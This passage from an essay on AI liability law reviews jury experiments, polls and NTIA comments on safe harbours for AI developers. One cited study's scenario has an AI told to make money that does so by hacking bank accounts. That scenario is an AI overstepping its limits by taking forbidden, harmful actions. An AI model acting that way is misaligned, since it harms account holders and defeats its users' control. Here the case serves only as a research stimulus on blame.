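| US adults, 2020 | 1,356 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| US adults, 2023 | 1,202 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| German adults, 2023 | 1,358 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 248 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Keeping to the standard helped the doctor in all three lay samples, but by less than one point on a seven-point scale in each. Among the German doctors, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Both effects were much smaller among US adults in 2023 than in 2020, so estimates of how jurors react to AI may go out of date quickly.

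These results probably overstate how much following the AI RMF would help a developer. The standard dose is a specific instruction about the act that caused the harm, whereas the AI RMF describes how a firm organises its work. In addition, the defendant was a doctor, not the company that made the software.

The experiments with mock jurors are relevant to the RISE Act. The Act would make the developer immune, leaving an injured patient to sue her doctor, and jurors may be lenient with a doctor who followed the AI's advice.

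### Blaming the AI system itself

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US adults cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and deleted business files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

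Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) at first gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 71 of 97 such answers, not all of that blame later moved to the company. Some people had increased everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim or the user received more than this would explain.

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. If the injury was worth $100,000, the victim would recover $15,000 less because of this change in a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault.

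Participants in a smaller experiment also readily blamed the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. The story did not include a developer, so the result does not show how much they would have blamed one.

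Neither experiment varied whether the company had followed a safety standard. But Nguyen's results suggest that some jurors would shift blame away from an AI firm even before it showed them any documents. A safe harbour would add to that advantage. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose a rule that would let a victim collect full damages from any one of the careless firms or users.

### Evidence for the jury or a statutory presumption

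Viscusi's results suggest that, without a statute, the firm behind the health assistant should explain to jurors what its testing changed rather than rely on having used an official method. Even if a statute made the judge tell jurors to presume that the firm was careful, they would still see the error tolerance, and some might decide that it rebutted the presumption. A complete defence would mostly avoid that problem.

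All of this assumes that jurors follow instructions. Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow model instructions on damages. A presumption is simpler than a formula for damages, so this is weak evidence that jurors would ignore a presumption. In a closer test, Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault could wipe out the victim's compensation or make one defendant pay for everything. Participants rarely moved their answers across the threshold that triggered these results. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of a presumption, since it suggests that jurors would not often bend the facts to avoid a harsh legal result. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on real verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so ends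 her claim.

A legislature could instead give more of the decision to judges. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared almost 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges and found the judges less prone to errors about risk and damages. This favours a defence that a judge can settle early, such as one based on a certificate. But in discrimination cases judges often accepted employers' policies without asking whether the policies worked, so they might be too lenient about a risk file that jurors would judge too harshly.

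Viscusi proposes a narrower safe harbour that protects a firm's analysis rather than the firm itself. If a company used the federal government's methods and found that a precaution cost more than it was worth, it could show jurors the analysis, but the victim could not introduce it first. The company would lose this protection if the analysis supported the precaution and the company skipped it. This would encourage honest records without ending anyone's claim. It would work less well for the health assistant, because no agency has published a method for deciding how many dosing tests are enough. The patient would also need to see the analysis before trial to find out whether the protection applied.

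### What people say they want

Opinion polls instead measure whether voters would accept a law. The wording matters a great deal, because a safe harbour has a condition and a reward, and a short question can easily leave one out. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes the idea as "some legal immunity" for companies that prove they are adhering to safety standards. An opponent of Illinois's SB 3444 could just as accurately ask whether AI companies should be exempt from liability when their products help to kill 100 people. The first wording makes the protection sound earned, while the second omits the condition. A large majority against the second would not show what the same people think of a rebuttable presumption.

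Questions about mandates tend to be biased in the opposite direction. "Should the government require safety tests for powerful AI?", for example, includes a benefit but no drawback. That omission matters. According to Axios, a national survey by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, found that nearly two-thirds of Americans use AI regularly and want stronger oversight, but they are "conflicted on how far regulation should go" and resist key trade-offs. Support for oversight in general is therefore poor evidence of support for a particular mandate.

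Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI labs, so it is not polling on the industry's behalf. But it does have a policy to promote, and a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing which options to offer and which answers to publicise, even if no single question is biased. A fairer poll would describe a mandate and a safe harbour in the same detail, including who bears the cost of each, and give random halves of the sample different wordings. If support differed by 20 points between the halves, neither figure would be much use to a legislator.

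Polls are also a poor guide to verdicts. Vidmar describes Richard Lempert's reanalysis of one of the jury experiments, in which people asked to act as jurors answered quite differently from people asked to respond as citizens. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should always pay damages might still find for a careful company as a juror. But public opinion affects whether a law lasts. Michigan repealed its immunity for drug companies after 27 years, and a firm has less reason to invest in meeting a standard if it expects voters to remove the legal protection for doing so.

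### What organisations told NTIA

The US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability before most of the current bills existed. It reported in March 2024 that only "a small minority" of commenters addressed safe harbours. Some doubted that AI firms should have one, but a number wanted one for researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who test AI systems in good faith. That is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, which protects the company that created the dangers rather than the people looking for them.

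More of the comments that NTIA quotes ask for clarity about who is liable. Google DeepMind wanted policymakers to clarify liability for misuse, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, asked where liability lies for harm caused by AI. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms "could hinder progress in AI". That warning is compatible with its later opposition to SB 3444, because a company can object both to bearing all of the liability and to bearing none.

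The best evidence for a safe harbour came from AIIM, an information management association. It said that insurers had owned AI tools for analysing crash photographs for years, but companies had been afraid to use them because of potential liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model predicts this problem, although this is one association's account. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago argued instead that procedural protections are not enough without "substantive, non-negotiable obligations", which is close to an argument for a mandate.

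NTIA also points to the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which recommended a safe harbour for software firms along with new liability rules. The strategy would have stopped powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, and set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Like Colorado's original defence, that safe harbour would have shielded firms from a burden the same law created, whereas SB 3444 and the RISE Act would remove existing liability.

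Consultation responses can't measure how common a view is, because organisations choose whether to reply and one comment may represent a single professor or thousands of companies. The responses are more useful for finding arguments that a poll would miss, such as the case for protecting researchers.

### An experiment that would compare the designs

No published experiment appears to have tested how jurors treat an AI firm that followed a safety standard, with and without a statutory presumption. A South Korean study, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), offers a good model. It asked 6,200 people to judge traffic accidents and varied whether a self-driving car had the latest safety technology, such as an infrared camera.

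A researcher could do the same with the health assistant. One group would read about a firm with no file, a second about a firm that followed the AI RMF, and a third about that same firm, with a judge's instruction to presume it was careful. Half of each group would also learn that the firm's tests showed a high error rate for kidney patients. With just under 400 people for each of the six versions, the experiment could usually detect a fall in findings of liability from 50% to 40%. Letting people deliberate in groups would cost more but answer one of Vidmar's main objections.

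If the presumption changed few verdicts, firms would have little reason to adopt a standard to earn it. If it led jurors to clear the firm even when they knew about the kidney patients, it would be protecting firms that ignored their own test results. The protection is meant to get more firms to test on kidney patients, but the experiment could not show whether it would.
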